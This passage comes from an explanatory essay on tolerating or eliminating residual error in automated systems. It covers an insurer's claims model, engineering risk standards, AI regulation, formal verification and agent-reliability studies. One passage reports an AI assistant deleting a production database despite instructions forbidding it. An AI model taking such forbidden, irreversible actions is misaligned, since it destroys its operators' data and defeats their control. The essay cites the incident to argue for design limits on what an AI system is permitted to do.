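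A hospital could instead hide the model's output for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them. Ansari and colleagues point out that this could put those patients at risk once doctors depend on the model. They also show that the results for unflagged cases stay reliable if the model influences doctors only through its alerts. A random audit of unflagged claims would therefore still work for the insurer.

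A prediction can also make itself come true. If a model predicts that a treatment won't help certain patients, doctors may withhold it, and the patients may then do badly, as predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves that a model can harm patients this way and still have good discrimination after deployment. It also concludes that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding treatment, because useful decisions would have changed the outcomes. This problem affects predictions of future events that people can influence. It matters less for a score that estimates whether a claims decision was correct, provided the auditor can establish the right answer independently.

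### Recalibration, rollback and a narrower scope

The response to an alarm depends on its cause. If the scores still rank claims well but have become too high, the insurer can recalibrate them, using audited claims as well as escalated ones. After the base rate of error doubled, recalibration would change a score of 0.95 to 0.88. That corrects the score but doesn't remove any of the 60 errors, so the insurer must decide again whether to act on those claims. If an error costs four times as much as a review, acting without review is still cheaper, because 0.88 is above the threshold of 0.75. But if the insurer has promised an error rate of at most 5% among automatic decisions, it has to send all of these claims to clerks.

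If accuracy fell after an update, the insurer can roll back to the previous version, provided the supplier keeps it available. The rollback has to restore the old prompt and threshold along with the old model. It won't help if the claims have changed, because the old model would be processing the same new claims.

Testing an update before it goes live is safer. Lång and colleagues plan to store the MASAI mammograms so that researchers can run new versions of the software on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. Chatrath and colleagues recommend choosing the escalation rule on one set of cases, freezing it, and testing it on a separate set. An insurer could require each new version to pass this test on recent claims.

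When errors are concentrated in one type of case, the operator can stop using the system for that type. If the insurer sent every flood claim to a clerk after the storms, the error rate among automatic decisions would fall from 11% to 3%. But the clerks would receive 800 claims a day instead of 400, and coverage would fall from 60% to 20%.

Epic's sepsis model has a restriction of this kind. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues found that between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital, met the criteria for sepsis within that period, so staff have to recognise sepsis in those patients without the model.

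## Tolerable error in regulated engineering

The insurer's residual error is 50 wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims. Monitoring will show whether that number is rising, but the insurer must decide whether 50 is acceptable. Engineers who build aircraft, nuclear reactors and medical devices face the same decision, and regulators usually won't allow their products into use until they have made it. The engineers set a tolerable level of risk, argue that the system meets it, and keep checking that it does once it is in use.

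### Hazard, risk and tolerability

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of flammable gas or, for the insurer, a system that can reject valid claims. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that safety standards such as ISO/IEC Guide 51 define risk this way, while the general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, a definition that can include good outcomes. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it.

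Residual error and residual risk can change separately. Suppose 49 of the insurer's 50 daily errors delay a refund by a week, and one leaves a family unable to repair a flooded house. Preventing 20 of the delays would cut the residual error by 40% but hardly affect the risk. Preventing the one serious error would cut the residual error by only 2% but reduce the risk much more.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it, and they accept a risk when they see little reason to reduce it further. The tolerable level of risk therefore depends on how likely the harm is, who would suffer it, and who benefits.

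### Limits set in advance

European and US regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner, meaning one that would probably destroy the aircraft, to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. European guidance on the rule, known as AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from. Historical records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the total:

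(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit of one in a billion thus applies to each failure condition, and all 100 together are allowed to cause one accident in 10 million flight hours. Less serious failures have looser limits, such as one in 100,000 hours for a failure that noticeably reduces safety margins. Under a second rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

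IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one scale for functions that act rarely, such as an emergency valve that has to close less than once a year, and another for functions that act often or continuously, such as a speed limiter.

| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous use |
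|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from a tolerable accident rate. Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the operator can tolerate one explosion in 50,000 years. The valve may then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which requires SIL 3. A function that failed on 5% of demands, the insurer's error rate, would fall in the lowest band. The standard also prescribes methods for designing and checking the software at each level.

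UK nuclear regulation uses two figures for each kind of accident risk. For a person outside the site, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety Assessment Principles* set a basic safety level of 1 in 10,000 for the yearly chance of death from accidents at the site, and an objective of 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 100 or more people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million per year. A new plant should at least meet the basic safety level. Once it meets the objective, inspectors need not press for more, though the operator still has a legal duty to make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Inspectors use these accident figures as guidance, but the limits on radiation doses in normal operation, such as 20 millisieverts a year for most workers, are law.

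### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires an operator to reduce risk below such limits, to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The usual authority is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may decline a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

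A disproportion factor turns this into a calculation. An operator should adopt a measure unless

cost > factor × value of the harm it prevents

Suppose a machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone each year, a guard would remove that risk for 30 years, and the operator values preventing a death at £2 million. The guard's expected benefit is 30 × £2,000,000 / 10,000 = £6,000. With a factor of 3, the operator should pay up to £18,000 for it, and with a factor of 10, up to £60,000. The law does not fix the factor. In evidence to the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry in the 1980s, HSE suggested factors of up to 3 for risks to workers and 2 to 10 for risks to the public, with higher factors for higher risks.

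The insurer's cost rule sends a claim to a clerk when the expected saving exceeds the price of a review, which is equivalent to a factor of 1. That is reasonable when the insurer would bear the loss, but harder to defend when the customer would. A factor of 3 would make a £10 review worthwhile for an expected harm of £3.34.

### Medical devices

ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, doesn't set a numerical limit. The manufacturer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, then works through these steps:

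1. Identify the hazards and estimate the probability and severity of each harm.
2. Reduce the risks by changing the design if possible, then by adding protective measures such as alarms, and then by giving users warnings and training.
3. Compare each residual risk with the criteria. If one is too high and further reduction isn't practicable, show that the medical benefit outweighs it.
4. Judge the overall residual risk of the device, since many small risks can add up to a large one.
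5. Collect information after the device goes on sale, and repeat the analysis if it reveals something new.

The probability of harm usually has two parts, the probability of an error and the probability that the error causes harm. If software misses 1 fracture in 500, and 1 in 20 missed fractures leaves a permanent injury, the probability of permanent injury is 1 in 10,000 for each patient with a fracture. A warning to check doubtful images might reduce the share of missed fractures that leave a permanent injury without changing how often the software misses one.

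Manufacturers often can't estimate the probability that ordinary software will fail. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, required them to assume that it would fail and to classify the software by how badly a failure could hurt someone. This is cautious, but it means a manufacturer can't get a lower classification by making a software failure less likely.

### Error budgets

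Internet companies treat tolerable error as something to spend. In Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a team sets a target for a service, and the gap between that target and perfection is its error budget. A service that must be available 99.9% of the time has a budget over 30 days of

0.001 × 30 × 24 × 60 = 43.2 minutes

If a faulty update takes the service down for 30 minutes, the team has 13.2 minutes of downtime left in its budget. When the budget runs out, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. If the budget is almost untouched, the team can release updates faster and take more risks.

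Under ALARP, an operator whose risk is below the limit must still look for practicable ways to reduce it, whereas an error budget permits failures up to the limit. Error budgets suit failures that are frequent enough to measure and easy to recover from, such as a web page that loads on the second attempt. The insurer could reasonably set a monthly budget for delayed refunds, but it should exclude the error that leaves a family in a flooded house. If both counted against the same budget, a month with few delayed refunds would appear to allow more of the serious errors.

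### When testing can't show the level

An internet company can measure its failures directly, but an aircraft maker can't do that for a failure it expects once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 34 years, and any change to the software would mean starting the test again.

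Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered two ways around the problem. The first is to record how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. But the remaining bugs take longer and longer to appear, so collecting the data for such a low failure rate would again take far too long. The second is to run several independently written programs and take a majority vote. Calculating the reliability of the combined system requires assuming that the programs fail independently, which nobody can confirm without an equally impractical amount of testing.

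Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record should lead someone to expect. Suppose the tester starts with no view about the failure rate, treats every rate as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without a failure. The probability of another s hours without a failure is

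t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the chance of no failure is 99% over the next 10 hours, 50% over the next 1,000 and 0.1% over the next million. Testers can be confident about a period much longer than the test only if they had strong reasons for confidence before testing began. Littlewood and Strigini examined possible sources of such confidence, including careful development, experience with earlier products, redundancy and mathematical proof, and found none strong enough to justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

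Their argument is about what anyone can know before the system enters service, and the software could still be extremely safe. Airlines have since flown software-controlled aircraft for many millions of hours, but that evidence came from flights with passengers on board.

Aviation regulators assess how software was developed instead of asking for its failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each program a level according to the worst effect of its failure and prescribes the work developers must do at that level. A program whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, such as tracing every line of code to a requirement, while one with only minor effects has to meet 26. Meeting these objectives makes serious mistakes less likely, but nobody can calculate a probability of failure from them.

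Testing can support more modest claims, such as one failure in 1,000 demands. An operator can therefore often avoid an untestable claim by adding a simpler backup, so that no single part has to be almost perfect.

### Redundancy and shared causes of failure

Suppose two shutdown systems each fail on 1 demand in 1,000. If they fail independently, both will fail on 1 demand in a million. A tester could then confirm each system's failure rate and multiply the two rates to get the joint rate.

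The calculation collapses if the systems share a cause of failure, such as a power supply, a maintenance error or a bug. Engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, the share of a system's failures that would also disable the other one. With a beta of 5%, the probability that both systems fail is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 1 in 20,000, or 51 times the figure for independent systems. Almost all of it comes from the shared causes, so a third identical system would hardly help. Under the UK nuclear principles, operators should generally not claim a probability of common-cause failure lower than 1 in 100,000 demands, however many systems they install.

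When the European rocket Ariane 5 first flew in 1996, its two navigation computers ran the same software. The rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for one calculation. The backup computer failed first, the main one failed a fraction of a second later for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. The second computer would have protected against a broken chip but not against a design error that both computers shared.

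Writing the software twice improves reliability less than it would if the two versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). They had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

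Eckhardt and Lee had given a mathematical reason the year before. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. It is high for hard inputs and low for easy ones. Even if two programmers never communicate, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program independently fails on 10% of those but never on the rest. Each program fails on 1 input in 1,000, but both fail on 0.01 × 0.1² = 1 input in 10,000, which is 100 times the product of their failure rates.

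The insurer has the same problem when it uses one model to check another, or gives a clerk only the photographs the system used. A phone call to the builder who removed the floor would be a more independent check.

### Safety cases and incident reports

Operators in several industries must write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, when no test can prove the whole claim. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator breaks the main claim into smaller ones, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions that connect them, so that a critic can challenge any step.

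Suppose the insurer claims that no more than 1 flood claim in 1,000 ends in a wrong rejection that nobody corrects. Its argument might be that the system wrongly rejects 5% of flood claims, clerks review every rejection and miss 10% of the mistakes, and appeals correct 80% of the rest:

0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001

The insurer can measure each number, but the multiplication assumes that a mistake the clerks miss is as likely as any other to be corrected on appeal. If both the clerk and the appeals officer rely on the same misleading survey, appeals will correct far fewer than 80% of the mistakes the clerks miss. Writing the argument down exposes this assumption, and the insurer can check it by counting appeals that succeeded after a clerk confirmed the rejection.

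Preparing a safety case can also turn into defending a decision already made. In 2006, the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had missed serious fire hazards. An independent critic with the time and authority to object is therefore as important as the safety case itself.

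Incident reports show whether the assumptions hold in service. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This encourages them to describe near misses that would otherwise leave no record. The reports can reveal new hazards, which someone must then act on, but they can't establish how common those hazards are, because nobody knows what share of incidents people report.

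The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates both points. Its flight control software could push the nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. In October 2018, the pilots of a Lion Air flight did not regain control, and the plane crashed. US regulators then estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the fleet's lifetime. They warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed five months after the first, bringing the total killed to 346. The insurer makes an assumption similar to Boeing's whenever it counts on a clerk to catch an error.

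### Can a neural network inspect welds?

In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to a neural network that detects weld defects in X-ray images. They tested it on 246 radiographs of four types: sound welds, cracks, porosity (gas pockets in the metal) and lack of penetration (where the weld does not extend through the full depth of the joint). The model labelled 231 (94%) correctly. It missed none of the 60 welds that lacked penetration, but it labelled 2 of 64 cracks and 7 of 45 porous welds "no anomaly".

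They compared three ways to use it:

- **Manual:** an inspector examines every radiograph for £350 and never makes a mistake.
- **Automated:** the company repairs whatever defects the model reports.
- **Hybrid:** the inspector checks a weld only if the model reports a crack or lack of penetration.

Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. Leaving a lack of penetration unrepaired costs an average of £97,500, an estimate that combines frequent small leaks with occasional ruptures. An unrepaired crack costs half as much, and unrepaired porosity costs a tenth as much. The table shows the expected cost per radiograph, including repairs and failures.

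| True state of the weld | Manual | Automated | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Crack | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

#### A perfect record that wasn't enough

The last row allows for missed defects even though the model found all 60 of these, because a model that misses 1 or 2 in 100 could still find 60 in a row. If it were certain to find every one, automation would cost only the £3,000 repair and save the £350 inspection.

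Di Francesco and colleagues accounted for this by starting from a neutral assumption, equivalent to having already seen the model give each of the four labels once to a weld of this type. After the 60 tests, the tally is 61 correct labels and one of each wrong label, so the estimated probability of "no anomaly" is 1 in 64. The expected cost of failures is then

£97,500 / 64 = £1,523

which is more than four times the price of an inspection. With the same starting assumption, the model would need a perfect record on 271 such welds before automation became cheaper than the inspector.

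The starting assumption has a large effect with so few tests. If each label had counted as a tenth of an observation instead of a whole one, the automated cost would have been about £3,159, making automation the cheaper option. The assumption of a perfect inspector matters just as much. At the study's costs, an inspector who missed more than about 1 in 80 of these defects would cost more than the model. Di Francesco and colleagues chose a perfect inspector as the hardest benchmark for the model to beat, and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. A company would need to measure its inspectors' error rate before relying on the comparison.

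#### Which method is cheapest overall

The best choice depends on how many welds are sound. Let x be that share, and suppose the three kinds of defect are equally common. The manual method then costs an average of £1,850 per defective weld and the hybrid £3,516. They cost the same when

350x + 1,850(1 − x) = 44x + 3,516(1 − x)

which gives x = 84.5%. Above that share, the hybrid's savings on sound welds outweigh its losses on defective ones. If every defect were a crack, the threshold would be 87.2%. Full automation is never the cheapest when the defects are equally common, because the hybrid is cheaper whenever automation beats manual inspection.

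The hybrid never sends a weld labelled "no anomaly" to the inspector, so it misses exactly the same defects as full automation. All nine defects that the model overlooked in the test would have gone into service. Confirming a crack that the model has correctly reported costs £350, so the hybrid costs more than automation on cracks. The inspector is useful mainly for preventing unnecessary repairs. The hybrid could also use a confidence score to send the most doubtful "no anomaly" welds to the inspector, but the study did not test this.

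#### The value of more tests

More testing is worth paying for only if the result could change the decision. On sound welds, the hybrid is so much cheaper that no plausible result would favour another method, so the study puts the value of further tests there at zero. On welds that lack penetration, tests might show that the model is reliable enough to replace the inspector. For 100 such radiographs, Di Francesco and colleagues estimate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107, so a company should not pay more than that for additional tests.

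The study treats model risk as ALARP once further checks would cost more than they gain, which is a weaker test than gross disproportion. Suppose a project has 1,000 welds, of which 900 are sound and the other 100 are split equally among the defect types. Manual inspection would cost £500,000 and the hybrid about £391,000, but the hybrid would leave about seven defects unrepaired, with expected failure costs of about £176,000. Avoiding those costs would take about £285,000 in extra inspections and repairs, or 1.6 times the benefit. The hybrid therefore passes the study's test, but with a disproportion factor of 2 or 3, the company would still have to inspect every weld by hand. The study doesn't separate injuries from financial losses, so this example shows only how much the choice of test matters.

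### Current rules for AI

The EU's AI Act takes an approach similar to that of the medical device standard. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, "is judged to be acceptable". Under Article 9(5), which contains this requirement, providers must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, and finally give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

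Article 9 doesn't give a number for acceptable risk, but Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand, which should stop them from choosing a target after seeing the results. The wording on cost is less clear than ALARP's. Article 9(5) refers to technical feasibility without mentioning expense, but Article 9(3) limits the article to risks that design, development or technical information can "reasonably" reduce.

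These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", amended the Act before its general application date of 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments also revise the rules on monitoring systems after sale, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Act's list of high-risk uses, as adopted in 2024, includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so a system that only settles claims for damaged property may fall outside these rules.

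The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit about an AI device, including its risk assessment, validation and monitoring plans. The FDA issued this draft for comment on 7 January 2025, marked "Not for Implementation". The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on its B-list, below its first priorities for the year to September 2026. The list is a plan, so it doesn't show that the final version has been published. A final version would still be a set of recommendations, so a manufacturer could use another approach that satisfied the law.

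In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced SR 11-7, their main guidance on models, which dated from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces the replacement jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance covers model development, validation, monitoring and governance, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank could apply it to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language model that writes to borrowers. The guidance is unenforceable, and the agencies say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

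The agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 4 November 2026, the OCC went further on its own and issued a framework for its bank examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

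The OCC's framework (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure increase, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a person can approve each action before it happens, or monitor the system with the practical ability to intervene. Banks may choose between these options based on factors such as how reversible the actions are and how many decisions are involved. They may also monitor both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. The law firm adds that the framework creates no enforceable standards, so each bank still has to decide how much error to tolerate and be ready to explain that decision to an examiner.

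## Should residual error be managed or eliminated?

An insurer that accepts 50 wrong decisions in every 1,000 claims has chosen to manage error. It measures the errors, limits them and tries to prevent the worst ones. It could instead aim for zero, on the grounds that an organisation that plans for mistakes may stop trying to prevent them.

### The case for managing error

Some errors can't be prevented at a reasonable price. For example, even a better model couldn't tell from the photographs what damaged the swollen floor.

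Preventing errors also gets more expensive as fewer remain. The clerks make about 20 mistakes on the 400 claims they review. Suppose a second clerk rechecks all 400 at £10 each and catches 19 of those mistakes. The insurer then spends about £210 to prevent each mistake, although the average error costs it only £40. A third clerk would cost another £4,000 to look for the one remaining mistake. The insurer would probably prevent more harm by spending that money on the few claims where a mistake could ruin someone.

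Reducing one kind of error to zero can also increase another. The insurer could avoid every fraudulent payment by rejecting all claims, or avoid every wrongful rejection by paying all claims. Any policy in between produces some errors of both kinds, so the insurer has to compare the harm each kind does.

### The case for eliminating it

A tolerated error rate can become an excuse for avoidable errors. Suppose a better model would cut the insurer's errors from 50 to 30 with the same clerks. A manager with a target of 50 could instead dismiss some clerks and keep the errors at 50. An error budget allows this, but ALARP guards against it by requiring errors to be as low as reasonably practicable.

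Automated errors also repeat. A model that misreads a new clause may make the same mistake on every claim involving it, in every office, on the same day, whereas a clerk will get a few claims wrong before a colleague notices. Even a modest-sounding rate of 50 wrong decisions a day adds up to more than 18,000 a year.

Some harms are permanent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An average over thousands of harmless commands would hide such a failure.

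### Removing hazards by design

Engineers combine the two approaches by eliminating particular hazards through design and managing the rest. The Replit assistant's instructions presumably made deletion less likely. Without permission to delete anything, the assistant could not have deleted the database, regardless of the model's output.

The insurer can do something similar by preventing its agent from paying more than £2,000 and letting only clerks reject claims. The model will still misjudge some claims, but it can't pay out £50,000 or reject a family's claim by itself. Aviation has a similar rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

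The disagreement is then about which hazards to eliminate. The case for eliminating a hazard is strongest when the harm is severe or permanent and the operator can remove the hazard without losing much of the system's benefit. With the payment cap, the insurer can still pay most claims automatically if most claims are small. Banning automatic payments would prevent more errors, but it would also remove the reason for having the system.

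### Wrong answers and unanswered questions

Whether error is irreducible depends on whether declining to answer counts as an error. If it doesn't, a system can avoid a wrong answer by declining. A program that looks up the excess in the customer's current policy, and replies "I don't know" if it finds no figure, will never invent one. Language models could avoid some wrong answers in the same way, because they learn to guess when tests give no credit for "I don't know".

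When the system can't determine what damaged the floor, it can decline to answer, but the customer still needs to know whether the insurer will pay. The insurer can choose which way to err. Suppose it receives 20 such claims a year, each for £3,000, and the policy covers half of them. If it pays all 20, it will eliminate wrongful rejections, which hurt customers, but spend £30,000 that it doesn't owe.

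A system must also detect when it should abstain. No threshold can separate the insurer's 30 wrong decisions at a score of 0.95 from the right ones with the same score. A system can avoid wrong answers in principle, but in practice this requires either far better discrimination or far lower coverage.

### What a proof can eliminate

Formal verification is the strongest example of elimination. It proves mathematically that a program has some property on every permitted input, whereas testing only checks the program on many inputs. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described how the company and its partner Theorem used the language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

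The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. The proofs cover 239 of the entry points that receive those inputs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. A proof also avoids the limits that the rule of three places on testing.

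Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense when producing a proof, because a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. This matters because the proofs are too long for any person to check by reading. They run to 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, or a billion according to Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*.

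Galois, a software company that works on formal methods, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that cheap proofs could free security teams from racing to fix one vulnerability after another. Proofs are also covering a wider range of programs. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a proof that covers a whole program compiled for x86 chips, which are much more widely used than the RISC-V design in Anthropic's proofs. Because the proof covers the compiled program, the result holds even if the compiler has bugs.

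#### What the proof leaves out

Anthropic's proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip and the Linux operating system. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the guarantee may fail. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger inputs or other entry points.

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. If the insurer's software deducts an excess of £25 instead of £250, it will overpay every customer without crashing.

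The insurer could write that rule down and prove that the software follows it, but the proof wouldn't show that the rule itself is right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had a model translate a piece of software into a formal language and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but point out that finding them doesn't show that the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, they argue, the hard part becomes choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles, who is optimistic about the field, adds that verified systems can still have bugs and that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

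The insurer could use formal verification to prove that its payment software never pays a claim twice or pays more than the policy allows, even when the model's output calls for it. But it can't prove that the model recognises a burst pipe, because nobody can write a formal definition of which photographs show one. A proof can therefore eliminate some consequences of the model's errors, but the errors themselves still need managing.

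### Will better models settle the question?

Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models become reliable without any special effort as they improve. They studied 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The models worked as agents on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second, from τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions, and then again under altered ones.

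| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five identical attempts at each task | Low for all models, and small models often did as well as large ones |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, new data formats, and tools that failed 20% of the time | Most agents coped with faults and new formats, but rewording still affected many |
| Predictability | The agent rated its confidence after each task | Calibration improved noticeably; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse |
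| Safety | A language model looked for broken rules and judged their severity | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Overall reliability, an average of the first three properties, rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average so that good results elsewhere could not hide a rare but disastrous action.

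The consistency measure shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time. If it always succeeds on the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, its consistency is 1, and an operator can learn which tasks to send to a person. If it succeeds on three of five attempts at every task, its consistency is 0.04, and the operator can't safely leave any task to it.

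In response to the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway, Rabanser and colleagues concede that a perfect model would be, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. An agent with an average success rate of a can't have a consistency below (2a − 1)², which is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. Better accuracy therefore raises this minimum, but the minimum is high only when accuracy is close to perfect.

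The study is limited to two sets of tasks and one way of turning each model into an agent, and developers have since released stronger models. It also reduced randomness in the models' output where possible, so agents in ordinary use might be less consistent.

#### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

More recently, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with four versions of the same problem. The researchers put every question to each model six times and calculated the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, would all be right. For a model that answers correctly five times out of six, that chance is one in three. To pass a family, a model must get all four versions right four times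 each, or 16 correct answers in total.

| Model | One attempt | Same question right four times | Whole family right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

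The five most consistent models averaged 85.8% on whole families, although each was right about 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. Small differences on single attempts became large differences on whole families. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on families.

Almost all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors were on questions it got wrong every time. Four attempts instead of one raised its chance of at least one right answer only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so comparing repeated answers would reveal almost none of these mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

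These figures exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People got only 90.8% of the original questions right, even after the researchers had removed any that fewer than three in four people could solve.

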